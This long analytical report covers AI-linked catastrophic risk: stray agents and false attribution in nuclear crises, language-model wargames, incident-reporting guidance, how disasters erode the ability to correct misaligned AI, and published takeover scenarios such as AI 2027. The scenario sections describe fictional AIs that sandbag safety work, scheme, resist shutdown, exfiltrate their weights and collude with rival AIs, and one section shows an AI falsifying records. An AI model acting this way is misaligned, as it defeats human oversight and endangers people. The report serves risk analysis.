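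The Olympic Destroyer malware contained deliberate false clues about who made it. It struck during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, disrupting the wireless network and the official website, so some visitors couldn't print their tickets. Analysts found some features that suggested North Korean hackers and others that suggested Chinese or Russian ones. The security company Kaspersky then showed that the malware's makers had forged a hidden part of the file to match North Korean malware. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies responsibility.

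Neither case involved AI, and neither led to retaliation against the wrong country. Investigators had weeks to correct the first impression, but leaders in a nuclear crisis might not have that long. The two cases may also make correction seem more likely than it is, because a mistaken attribution becomes known only if somebody later corrects it.

A stray agent could leave misleading clues without intending to. If it used stolen credentials or attacked from a computer it had taken over, investigators would first trace the attack to the owner of those credentials or that computer. Malicious software that an agent published could also spread to two rival states at once, much as in a double-sided attack.

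### Crises played by language models

AI may also influence how officials interpret an incident, since governments are exploring language models as advisers. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which copies of the same model controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested, which are now long out of date, showed some tendency to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

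Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

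The game also included occasional accidents, in which the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The model was told about the mistake, but its opponent saw only the act. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Accidents were most disastrous when the players were already close to the top of the escalation ladder.

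Some models considered exploiting their accidents. Gemini reasoned that its opponent probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains. A government whose AI agent has acted outside its instructions could be similarly tempted to stay silent about it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but Payne's figure is the share of games, not decisions, that included a nuclear strike. A single tactical strike by either side was enough for a game to count, and games lasted about 16 turns on average.

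Payne's results are also weak evidence of how human leaders would act. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and says the models were significantly more aggressive. If so, his simulations are better evidence about the advice leaders might get from AI than about what leaders would do.

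Even as evidence about the advice models would give, these results depend on how a researcher asks the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a fictional crisis and varied only the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer. When the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, all nine took part. A model that plays ruthlessly in a game might therefore refuse to help a real official, unless the official's software also presented the decision as an exercise.

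### Why intrusions have rarely led to war

States have mostly answered cyber operations with restraint. Iran did not launch military strikes over Stuxnet, and the United States answered the costly NotPetya attack with sanctions. States can also use cyberattacks in place of military force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

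This record is good evidence that an ordinary intrusion in calm times won't start a war, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, when the two sides were already exchanging fire. Restraint has also been easier because governments had time to decide how to respond. Britain and the United States took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. None of these operations disabled a nuclear power's warning system during a standoff.

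AI Frontiers adds that political leaders would never hand their most important decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. A US defense law for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

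Laws and pledges can change, but the argument about leaders' incentives is persuasive. A pledge of human control would stop an AI system from launching missiles, but it would not stop a human leader from ordering a launch because of a false belief, as happens in a catalytic crisis. AI Frontiers accepts that AI makes humans more likely to decide to go to war, partly through deception and miscalculation. It also warns that maneuvering hypersonic missiles, which avoid detection for longer, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

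AI might instead reduce misunderstandings. Zatsepina reviews proposals to use it for more reliable warning systems, faster analysis of a rival's moves and crisis training for leaders. She doubts that these benefits will outweigh the dangers, because the benefits depend on transparent systems, agreed procedures and more trust than nuclear rivals usually have. She also argues that Russia and Western countries understand deterrence differently, so systems built on their separate assumptions may misread each other's signals. Her analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure the benefits or the dangers.

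### Notices, hotlines and the October guidance

The state whose agent strayed could try to correct the mistake by admitting it, but a guilty state might call its attack an accident too. Suppose an innocent government always sends a notice and an attacker sends a false one half the time. The notice then reduces the crisis government's estimate of the probability of an attack from 57% to 40%. If the notice must include records that are hard to fake, and only one attacker in ten can produce them, the estimate falls to about 12%. A notice would also be more convincing if it arrived before the victim discovered the intrusion than if it followed an accusation.

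Nuclear rivals have used such notices before. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The two countries had set up a hotline in 1963, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to add channels for cyber incidents.

Hotlines work only if someone answers and passes the message on. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently never reached the Russian radar operators. Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance who receives a notice about a stray AI agent and what the notice must contain.

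A government also can't report an incident that it doesn't know about. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers notify their government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. But OpenAI first found evidence of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. A 24-hour deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened that delay, so early detection is as important as quick reporting.

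In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the government's preferred term for AI). The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the actions of an agent that an attacker has hijacked don't count. A foreign government needs the same distinction to tell an accident from an attack.

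The guidance recommends ten practices to developers, including restricting agents' network access, building ways to shut agents down quickly and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents. The last three cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Public reports could also help foreign governments judge how often agents stray. Derek Johnson notes that the agencies also warn companies against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their agents.

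The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

Secret military and intelligence operations are a harder problem, because a notice would reveal that the government had sent the agent to spy, and perhaps which networks it had entered. The government might prefer to say nothing and hope the victim never finds out.

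## How could a smaller disaster weaken our ability to correct misaligned AI?

Correction capacity is society's ability to notice that an AI system is misaligned, find out why, and then stop, repair or replace it. A war, pandemic, grid failure or financial collapse could damage this capacity even if it were far too small to be a catastrophe itself. A fault that people would normally have fixed might then last long enough to cause a catastrophe.

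### What it takes to correct an AI system

Suppose an AI system manages deliveries of medicine to a country's hospitals. Its training rewarded punctuality, and it has begun to falsify the records of late deliveries. Correcting it takes five things:

- **Noticing the problem.** Someone has to compare the records with what actually arrived. In a pandemic, the pharmacists who would do this are ill or overworked, and shortages have so many causes that a false record doesn't stand out. A grid failure could cut off the data that monitoring software needs.
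- **Agreeing that it is real.** The company, the hospitals and the government have to accept the same explanation. In a war, officials may blame enemy sabotage or dismiss the warning as enemy propaganda.
- **Having authority to act.** Someone must be entitled to order a shutdown. A financial collapse could bankrupt the operator and leave its creditors arguing over who is in charge. War can blur responsibility too, although emergency powers may make a shutdown easier to order.
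- **Having skilled people and working infrastructure.** Engineers who know the system need computers on which to retrain and test it. A war may kill or conscript them, a financial collapse may cost them their jobs, and a blackout may stop the computers.
- **Being able to do without the system.** Hospitals need staff, stocks and manual procedures to last through the repair. A pandemic uses up the first two, and a financial collapse leaves no money to replace them.

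If each part works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work at once about 77% of the time. If a disaster lowers each figure to 80%, that falls to about 33%. Failures in a disaster often share a cause, so they tend to coincide. The chance that all five work is then higher than 33%, but when correction fails, several parts are likely to fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an unexpected combination of failures may affect several protections at once, and advise building recovery capacity before a crisis.

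### Risk factors and layers of defense

Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, which could destroy humanity's potential by themselves, from risk factors, which increase other risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. He guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts the total at one in six, so such wars contribute a risk of about one in 60. That is roughly 17 times his estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause, so most of that risk must come through other dangers.

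These figures are rough guesses. Ord also warns that the concept is easy to abuse, because people could argue that almost any good cause, such as better education, reduces existential risk.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe what a risk factor damages. Humanity has three layers of defense: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. (They use "catastrophe" for smaller events too.) A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

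p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance of getting past prevention, g is the chance of then getting past response, and e is the chance of then getting past resilience. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, p is 0.1%. A war that doubled both g and e would raise p to 0.4%, even if it had no effect on how the danger began.

Correcting misaligned AI is mostly the job of the response layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a threat is more likely to get past this layer if it makes cooperation harder, isn't obviously dangerous, or moves very fast. A misaligned AI system could have all three properties, and a smaller disaster would make cooperation harder still. The resilience layer would probably offer less protection, since it relies on isolated communities and stored food, which could help people survive an AI catastrophe but not regain control from a system that had taken it.

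The formula treats each danger separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modeled interactions between layers or between dangers, but they give a real, small-scale example of one. In 1977, a bomb at one airport in the Canary Islands diverted planes to another, on Tenerife. The parked planes blocked the usual route to the runway, which removed a safeguard against collisions because departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway itself. Two of them collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

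### A double catastrophe from climate research

The most detailed study of one disaster removing the protection against another is about the climate. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, examine a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Their scenario has five steps:

1. Governments start spraying, which keeps temperatures stable.
2. Greenhouse gas emissions continue, so the amount of warming that the particles hide keeps growing.
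3. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Everyone has a strong reason to make sure this happens.
4. A pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster destroys the ability to continue.
5. The hidden warming returns at about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate when they wrote. Survivors who could have fed themselves in a stable climate no longer know which crops to plant, and the scientists who could have advised them are gone.

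Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but think survivors might adapt and rebuild. The two disasters could partly offset each other, because smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth for a while as the particles disappeared.

The worst outcome requires a first disaster that is both large and widespread. If many countries could do the spraying, even the Second World War, or the First World War and the 1918 flu together, would not have stopped it, because both left major industrial countries intact. If only one country did it, a local disaster could end the program, but other countries could resume spraying and phase it out slowly.

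Critics such as Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, conclude that backup equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries would protect the spraying system against all but the most extreme catastrophes. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, reply that this expects too much of governments in a crisis. Countries would have only several months to restart spraying before rapid warming began, while they were also trying to restore food, power and health care. Tang and Kemp call the hidden warming a latent risk because it stays dormant until society is vulnerable. Although spraying would make the likely outcomes milder, it would make the unlikely ones much worse.

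Monitoring an AI system, like spraying, works only while people keep doing it. If reviewers and monitoring software keep a partially misaligned system from causing harm, a disaster that removes them also leaves the misalignment unchecked. The people who know a leading model well enough to repair it mostly work for one company, so a local disaster could do more damage than in Baum and colleagues' scenario, which involves many countries. The analogy is weaker in other ways. The warming that spraying masks is certain to return once spraying stops, but an unmonitored AI system may never do anything harmful. AI also needs electricity and working computers, whereas greenhouse gases need no upkeep.

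Ord doubts that double catastrophes add much to the total risk, because two independent disasters that each have a one in 100 chance would coincide only one time in 10,000. He says it is hard to find realistic numbers that make the combination important, though he would welcome attempts.

AI could be an exception by his own figures, because he puts the risk from unaligned AI at about one in 10. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster large enough to weaken our ability to correct misaligned AI, and such a disaster raises the AI risk from 10% to 15%. The chance of such a disaster then adds one percentage point to the total risk. This is 100 times the one in 10,000 above, because neither event is rare. Ord makes a similar point about climate change. He thinks it might raise the largest risks, such as AI, by about a tenth because it would strain governments and international institutions.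 But the 20% and 15% are invented, and someone who thinks the AI risk is tiny, or that a disaster would hardly change it, should accept his original objection.

### Slow erosion or a sudden takeover

The first disaster could be a series of smaller disruptions rather than a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many such disruptions caused by AI could gradually weaken society until a further shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, as opposed to decisive risk, in which one event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe by itself.

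| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One extremely capable system | Many AI systems causing local disruption |
| Spread | Reaches nearly every part of society | Moves through particular sectors, whose problems then reinforce one another |
| Course | Sudden and in one direction | Gradual, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |

Kasirzadeh's main example takes place in 2040. Fabricated media have destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments and criminals use AI to spy on people. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and AI faults that had seemed minor disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries are too distrustful and too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

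In this story no AI system seizes power and much of the harm comes from misuse, so *Against racing to AGI* lists accumulative risk separately from takeover by misaligned AI. The same erosion could still make a takeover easier. Fabricated media would make it harder for people to agree that a system was misaligned, and distrust of governments would weaken their authority to stop it. Gradual erosion gives people years to notice and repair the damage, but they may have very little time to respond to a sudden takeover.

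One objection is that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed by spreading from one region to disrupt the whole world. Covid is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Grey and Segerie, who also discuss accumulative risks, consider a collapse with no eventual recovery extremely unlikely.

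The example also doesn't show that a modest shock would be enough, since blackouts across three continents would be a major disaster even for a healthy society. It is a thought experiment without probabilities. Kasirzadeh proposes simulations and monitoring to look for signs that society is approaching a breaking point. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that disruption from AI may come as a cascade of harms, and recommends research on protecting economic, biological and information systems together.

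### Emergency dependence on AI

A disaster can also give people good reasons to rely on AI more. Suppose that in a pandemic a third of the staff who plan medicine deliveries fall ill, and the government lets an AI system take over. It works well, so the hospitals stop practicing the manual procedure and the planners find other jobs. By the time someone finds the falsified records, nobody can run deliveries without the system.

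This dependence raises the amount of evidence needed to justify a shutdown. Let q be the probability that the system is dangerously misaligned, H the number of people it would kill if it is, and K the number who would die because of a shutdown. If a shutdown would prevent all the harm from misalignment, it saves lives on average when qH is greater than K, or

q > K/H.

Suppose H is 50,000. Before the pandemic, a shutdown would have killed 500 people, so it would have been justified if the probability of dangerous misalignment was above 1%. After the pandemic, a shutdown would kill 15,000 people, so the probability would have to be above 30%. Engineers who think the probability is 10% would have shut the system down before the pandemic but would leave it running now.

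Leaving the system running may be the right decision if 50,000 deaths is the worst that could happen. If it could help cause a catastrophe that killed four billion people, a one in 200,000 chance of that would justify a shutdown that caused 15,000 deaths. But officials would have to accept thousands of nearly certain deaths to prevent something many of them would consider far-fetched.

Stopping one system may not be enough if it has copied itself or taken over other computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers measures that restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. Such measures could do great harm, so the paper recommends preparing society to withstand them, for example with national plans for supplying food and water. It says the public can't tell how well existing plans would cope with losing infrastructure on that scale. A country that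 had just used up its reserves in another disaster would be much less able to withstand these containment measures.

Relying on AI in an emergency can also protect people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how AI could help detect outbreaks and respond to them quickly. Refusing this help after a disaster could lead to many deaths and slow the recovery that human oversight depends on. The danger comes mainly from losing the alternatives to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure and the power to challenge an AI system's decisions. A government could also set an end date for emergency use and keep rehearsing the manual procedure, though both require money and staff when these are scarcest.

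### How institutions have coped with several shocks

The evidence that disasters weaken institutions comes mostly from other fields. Tang and Kemp cite research showing that climate hazards made it harder for governments to respond to Covid. They also describe countries competing for vaccines instead of cooperating. By one estimate they cite, three billion more doses would have cost $18 billion to $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, at least 145 times the cost, yet production remained far too low. Governments that pass up such a large return may also fail to pay for AI oversight in an emergency, even when it is clearly worth the money.

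The false warning about Florida during the Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel, because the operators had a working radar but had lost the information they needed to interpret it. Engineers monitoring an AI system could likewise lose the colleagues or outside reports they rely on to understand its behavior.

These examples support only a weak inference about AI. None of them measured how well people oversee an AI system during a disaster, and producing vaccines is very different from repairing a model. Many AI engineers can work from home, so a pandemic might disrupt them less than it disrupts hospitals. Researchers also tend to study responses that failed, which makes institutions look more fragile than they are. In Ord's interview, host Robert Wiblin says that disasters killing millions happen much less often than he would have predicted, and he wonders whether he underestimates how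 much effort goes into preventing them.

Given this evidence, a disaster would plausibly weaken our ability to correct misaligned AI, but we can't estimate by how much. Disasters can also prompt reform or halt AI development.

### Would the AI keep running?

A disaster that destroys human institutions may also destroy the electricity, chips and networks that advanced AI needs. Tang and Kemp write that an extreme solar storm could cause widespread electrical failures lasting months or even years. A misaligned system can't do anything without power, so nobody would need to agree to shut it down.

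This objection is strong for the worst disasters, but weaker for those that damage human oversight more than computers. Consider a misaligned system already in service, with these invented figures:

| Disaster | Chance that the AI keeps running | Chance that people fail to correct it if it does | Chance that it runs uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 90% | 40% | 36% |
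| Severe | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Nearly total | 1% | 95% | 1% |

The danger is greatest after a moderate disaster that leaves most computers working but many people unable to oversee them. A pandemic or financial collapse could have this effect because neither directly damages machines. A war or grid failure is more likely to disrupt both the computers and human oversight. Even then, data centers may keep running, because they have backup generators and a government may give them priority for electricity if hospitals or air defenses depend on them. Chips can also keep working for years after the factories that made them close.

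The loss of advanced AI might also be temporary. Wiblin suggests that a much smaller population might have too few researchers and factories to make microprocessors. Ord replies that the world kept developing when it had only a billion people, and that survivors would understand many modern technologies. If they rebuilt advanced AI, they would face the alignment problem again, perhaps without the specialists who had worked on it.

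A blackout also cuts society off from the AI it depends on. If hospitals can no longer deliver medicine without the system, a power failure causes the same deaths as a deliberate shutdown, with no chance to prepare.

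## What do published scenarios that join a race to misalignment describe?

Several writers have published scenarios that run from ordinary AI development to a catastrophe. Most include both a race and a misaligned AI system, but a scenario can include a race that the catastrophe doesn't depend on. A scenario is a hybrid in the strict sense if removing either the race or the misalignment, while keeping the other, would prevent the catastrophe.

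### A vote to keep racing

The best-known story of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, which the authors considered more likely, events run as follows:

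1. China has about an eighth of the world's computing power for AI and is some six months behind. In February 2027, its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
2. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to build better ones. By September, 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 doesn't reason in English, so people can't read its thoughts. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas. It now wants to continue its research and gain influence, whatever OpenBrain wants.
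3. Testers find that Agent-4 does some safety research better when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The probes sometimes give false alarms, so the evidence is inconclusive.
4. The safety team asks to stop using Agent-4. But DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue after some quick fixes.
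5. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. China has now fallen three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, who agrees with them.
6. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Commanders put aside their doubts about taking people out of decisions. Both countries create special zones where AI systems run factories with few rules.
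7. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. People think it will serve both nations, but it is really a compromise between two misaligned AIs that didn't want to fight each other.
8. By 2030, Consensus-1 has enough robots to manage without people. It releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

Rivalry with China plays a part in the theft, which also makes the race closer, and in the vote, the refusal to pause and the military buildup. It matters most in the vote, where two members changing sides would have reversed the result. However, the committee has other reasons to continue. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the company and defense officials who decide would lose a lot of power by slowing down. It also describes the race as an excuse the AI uses to get people to deploy it more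 widely, which they already wanted to do. OpenBrain has American competitors too. Without the race with China, the catastrophe would therefore be less likely, but it might still happen.

Without the misalignment, Consensus-1 would have no reason to kill anyone. The race could still end in war, or a few people could use obedient AI systems to seize power, and *AI 2027* warns of both.

The AI Futures Project's slowdown ending starts from the same evidence, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the hidden channel through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. When researchers question the isolated copies, their contradictory answers expose enough lies to justify a shutdown. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in readable English, so it can't plot without people noticing. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4,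 so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president makes other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. By January 2028, researchers have used Safer-1 to develop an aligned successor.

The race still causes harm in this ending. China suspects that its own AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails. In the United States, some researchers beg for more time to check the superintelligent Safer-4 but don't get it. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, and most people end up prosperous, although a small committee controls the AI. China's AI secretly betrays its own government in exchange for resources in space.

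Comparing the endings therefore shows what a decision to slow down might achieve, but not what would happen without a race. The good outcome also depends on researchers solving alignment within a few months. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending without such a quick solution, but couldn't find believable geopolitics that would give people more time. On these assumptions, the race matters most if alignment can be solved, but only slowly. If it took only weeks, even a close race would leave enough time, and if nobody could solve it, a pause would help only while it lasted.

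### AIs that turn states against each other

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI mostly benefits from a rivalry that already exists. Steven Veld wrote a follow-up for the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which misaligned AIs deliberately make the rivalry worse. The two main changes from the original are that three American companies are nearly level and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

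Competition first leads one company to release a model too early. The model removes a rarely used safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Meanwhile, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI. The United States and China both stop running Agent-4, but it has already copied itself elsewhere. It then publishes its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments resist American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Iran, begin using it.

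The two misaligned AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning people against one another. They spread anti-American propaganda, and Agent-4 also helps criminals, which makes governments more willing to accept its help against crime. In December 2027, Iranian drones strike an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further AI development. An aligned American AI advises restraint, and the United States limits its retaliation. The misaligned AIs then settle for three quarters of outer space, leaving the Earth and the remaining quarter to people and the aligned AI.

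This outcome falls short of a catastrophe, since people keep some control over their future. But Veld also finds it plausible that the deal would break down, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover. That version would be a fairly clear hybrid. If states were not rivals, Agent-4 would have no foreign thieves to help it and few governments willing to run it. And no AI would be trying to start a war without misalignment, though other countries might still attack American data centers for fear of being left behind.

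Lifland's comments on AXRP help explain why a rival state is so useful to an escaping AI. Leading companies control most of the computers that can run advanced models, so an AI that escaped alone would soon fall behind the ones still inside those companies, and it could also get caught. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 therefore stays at OpenBrain and gains power by being useful. A rival state with its own data centers could instead supply an escaping AI with computers.

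Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) also includes a war, a case of catalytic escalation with an AI as the third party. A misaligned AI called U3 gains control of the company that built it, helps start a war between the United States and China, and attacks humanity with biological weapons. As Lifland remembers the plot, U3 has vaccines and gives them only to countries that agree to help it.

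Without the hostility between the two countries, U3 would have no war to start, but it would still have its biological weapons. A system that capable might find another way to keep governments busy, so the catastrophe could well still happen. U3 would have no reason to start the war or release the weapons if it were not misaligned.

### When competition or misalignment is enough

In Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario, from a 2021 essay on failures involving many AI systems, companies adopt AI systems that make better business decisions than human managers. Companies that refuse fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually need nothing from the human economy. Their goods are so cheap that regulators struggle to show any harm. By the time people realize that the companies' goals don't include human survival,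 nobody can stop them, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. The scenario involves no war and no single AI that plots against people.

The story depends on a commercial race, because without competition a company could keep human managers and still survive. It is less clear whether the story also depends on misalignment. Each AI system might do exactly what its company asked for, such as raising production, while the companies together destroyed what everyone needs to live. Critch argues that aligning each system with its own operator may not be enough. But the companies' owners presumably want to stay alive, and a system that served their wider interests would warn them and help them agree on limits. The answer therefore depends on whether an "aligned" system serves those interests or only follows the company's instructions.

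Of these scenarios, the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) depends least on a race. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and manipulates people into helping it. It releases a disease that makes the survivors more dependent on AI, and eventually everyone dies. Other companies are also developing AI, which leaves less time for caution. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone no matter who built it, because those methods can't reliably give it the goals its makers want. If they are right, ending the race would only delay the catastrophe unless people used the time to find a fundamentally better method or agreed never to build such a system.

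| Scenario | Main rivalry | Means of harm | Without the race | Without the misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | United States and China | Biological weapons | Less likely, but possible | No AI takeover; war or a power grab still possible |
| Veld, if the deal fails | Companies and many states | War and biological weapons | Much less likely | No AI takeover; war still possible |
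| Critch | Companies | Loss of vital resources | Probably prevented | Depends on what alignment includes |
| Clymer | United States and China | War and biological weapons | Could well still happen | Prevented |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Companies, in the background | Disease, then superintelligence | Delayed | Prevented |

Misalignment is therefore necessary for the AI takeover in four of the five stories, while the importance of the race varies. These are judgments about fictional worlds, and nobody can say exactly how each story would continue without a race, because so much else would be different. "The race" can also mean competition between states, between companies or both.

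### Forecasts, illustrations and warnings

The writers differ in how literally they want their stories to be taken. The AI Futures Project says it aims for predictive accuracy. According to Lifland, the team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the main points, including the timing, the misalignment and the government's role, then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. Veld says his events are the ones he considers most likely, given the starting point. Clymer calls his story a worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect AI to progress that fast. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending but present Sable's path as one of many. Critch wanted to illustrate how a catastrophe could happen without any one system being responsible.

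The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. When it published the scenario, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding was 2030. In July 2025, the team changed its model, which moved the model's median a year and a half later.

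The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

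The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, as it does in the original scenario. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching such a speed by November at less than 4%.

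The original timing now looks much better than it did a year ago. But a forecast that can change so much in three months deserves a wide margin of error. Good predictions about the speed of AI research also don't show that the systems will be misaligned or that a committee will choose to continue.

The group has also moved from describing a race to proposing how to prevent one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's July essay recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027* was not meant as a recommendation, and its authors warned that they disagreed with many of the choices made even in the slowdown ending.

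### How much can a story prove?

Critics often say that vivid detail makes these stories feel more likely than they are. Lifland says on AXRP that the team chose the scenario form partly because a story feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. This helps communication but makes the criticism more serious.

The full story is unlikely even by its authors' own estimates. Lifland recalls that they gave the particular goals of their misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, though many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If these two details were independent, the story as written would have a probability of at most 10%, even if everything else in it were certain.

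Lifland replies that every real future contains many unlikely details, and that leaving out all surprises would also be unrealistic. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chose the most likely outcome every month would never include one, but over three years the chance of at least one would be about 67%.

This is a good defense of details that could change without affecting the outcome, such as which misaligned goals Agent-4 has or which weapon Consensus-1 uses. It is a weaker defense of steps the whole chain depends on. For example, Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goals it wants, although Agent-4's human developers had failed at the same kind of task. Lifland's explanation is that Agent-4 is far more capable than they are and probably puts at least a thousand times as much effort into the problem. If alignment is hard even for such a system, Salib's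 argument against self-improvement would apply to Agent-4, and the middle of the race ending would have to change.

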